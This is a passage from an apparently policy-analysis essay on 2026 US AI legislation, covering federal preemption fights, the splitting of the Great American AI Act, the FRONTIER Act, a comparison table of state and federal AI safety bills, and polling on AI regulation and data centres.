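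Some Republicans also objected. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called preemption a "non-starter". Doug Fiefia, a state legislator in Utah, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but he objected to a three-year limit on state action because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

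These opponents objected mainly to losing state laws and the power to pass more. None of them said that the draft gave workers too little money. Distribution still mattered indirectly, because unions and child safety groups value state power partly as a way to pursue their own aims. But the episode is better evidence about how hard it is to trade away state authority than about how including payments affects a safety bill.

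Bullock thinks a narrower trade could have worked. He expects that most safety advocates, and some other opponents, including child safety advocates, would have supported the draft or stayed neutral if it had preempted only state laws on catastrophic risk and put stronger federal ones in their place. He considered the draft the best federal framework so far, but worse than nothing as written, because its preemption clause was vague and courts would probably apply it to other state laws too.

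#### What happened to the draft

The draft's sponsors split it up by subject because a single bill could have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The House Science Committee cleared the research and technology bills in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act, which contains the frontier safety rules, went to another committee. Obernolte hoped to recombine the bills for a vote in December. Safety and workforce policy ended up in separate bills because of how the House divides its work, not because legislators had accepted the economic case for separation.

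Combined bills may face the same obstacle in the next Congress. Some Democrats want a select committee on AI, but Lau and colleagues cite a report that several incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions.

The FRONTIER Act came close to the trade that Bullock recommended. Its preemption clause is narrow and leaves state protections for minors in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Trahan's office quoted nine organisations that praised it. But influential Democrats objected to limiting the states. Ted Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as caucus chair in November, has said he would reject a bill that stops states from exceeding federal standards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

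Trahan's November outline, which would let stronger state laws survive, moved further towards the opponents' position. This is some encouragement for people who thought waiting would bring a better offer. But the outline is not yet law, and if Republicans will support safety duties only in return for real preemption, it may satisfy the alliance and still fail in the Senate.

Leicht concedes that the June draft would probably never have passed anyway. He is more worried about its effect on politicians who might propose other unusual compromises. Carson's group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. *Roll Call* reported that the campaign began the week the draft came out, which suggests the group's opposition to preemption did not depend much on what the draft offered in return. A politician who saw this might well keep quiet about the next compromise.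 Trahan, however, changed her bill in response to the pressure and has not given up on it.

### Comparing the bills

| Bill | Main safety measure | Distributive content | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Safety plans, audits and shutdown capability | Planned public computing cluster | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Published frameworks and incident reports | Same cluster, not funded by the law | In force |
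| New York RAISE Act | Published frameworks and incident reports | None | In force from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, with independent audits | None | In force from January 2027 |
| Data centre moratorium | Halt until Congress requires approval of AI products | Halt until workers and the public share the gains | Not passed |
| Great American AI Act | Published frameworks, incident reports and audits | Workforce research, education and public computing | Split into separate bills |
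| FRONTIER Act | Published frameworks, incident reports and audits | None | Not passed |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Federal power to slow or shut down AI systems | None | Not passed |

The narrow state bills became law, but so did SB 53, which combines the two aims. Congress has passed neither kind of bill. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act has a Republican cosponsor and no distributive content, yet in late November it was still in the committee that received it in July.

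Eight bills cannot show whether combining the aims causes a bill to pass or fail. They came before different legislatures in different years, and their safety duties varied in strength as much as their distributive content varied. Democrats controlled all three states, while Republicans controlled Congress. Sponsors also choose what to combine, and one who expects to lose may write an ambitious bill to rally supporters, as Sanders seems to have done with the moratorium. The failure of such a bill is weak evidence of how a modest combination would fare.

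### Public opinion and willingness to act

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which 65% of respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. In an NBC survey, 46% had a negative impression of AI and 26% had a positive one.

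Neither result shows support for a particular law, because someone who wants more regulation might favour the RAISE Act, a halt on data centres or a rule about children's use of chatbots. These questions also don't show whether a wealth fund would make a safety bill more popular. Researchers could test that by describing the same safety bill to two similar groups, telling only one that it includes payments to households, and comparing the answers.

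*The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a 2025 poll by Seismic in which every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI. McCoy could take this as proof that safety advocates need to pair their cause with a more popular one. Leicht could reply that allies would give up such a low-ranked cause first in a negotiation.

In an NBC exit poll from the November 2026 midterm elections, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But this result combines two subjects, so a voter worried about human extinction could have given the same answer as one worried about her electricity bill or one who wanted a data centre for the jobs.

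People who campaign against data centres may not want a national law at all. Almost two-thirds of the speakers in Howell Township mentioned water, a concern that the developer could address by building somewhere else. Local campaigns also seem to be effective. Developers cancelled more than 25 data centre projects in 2025 after local opposition, according to figures from the news site Heatmap quoted in *Understanding AI*. But one developer that withdrew a project in Matthews, North Carolina, proposed a similar one about a hundred miles to the north.
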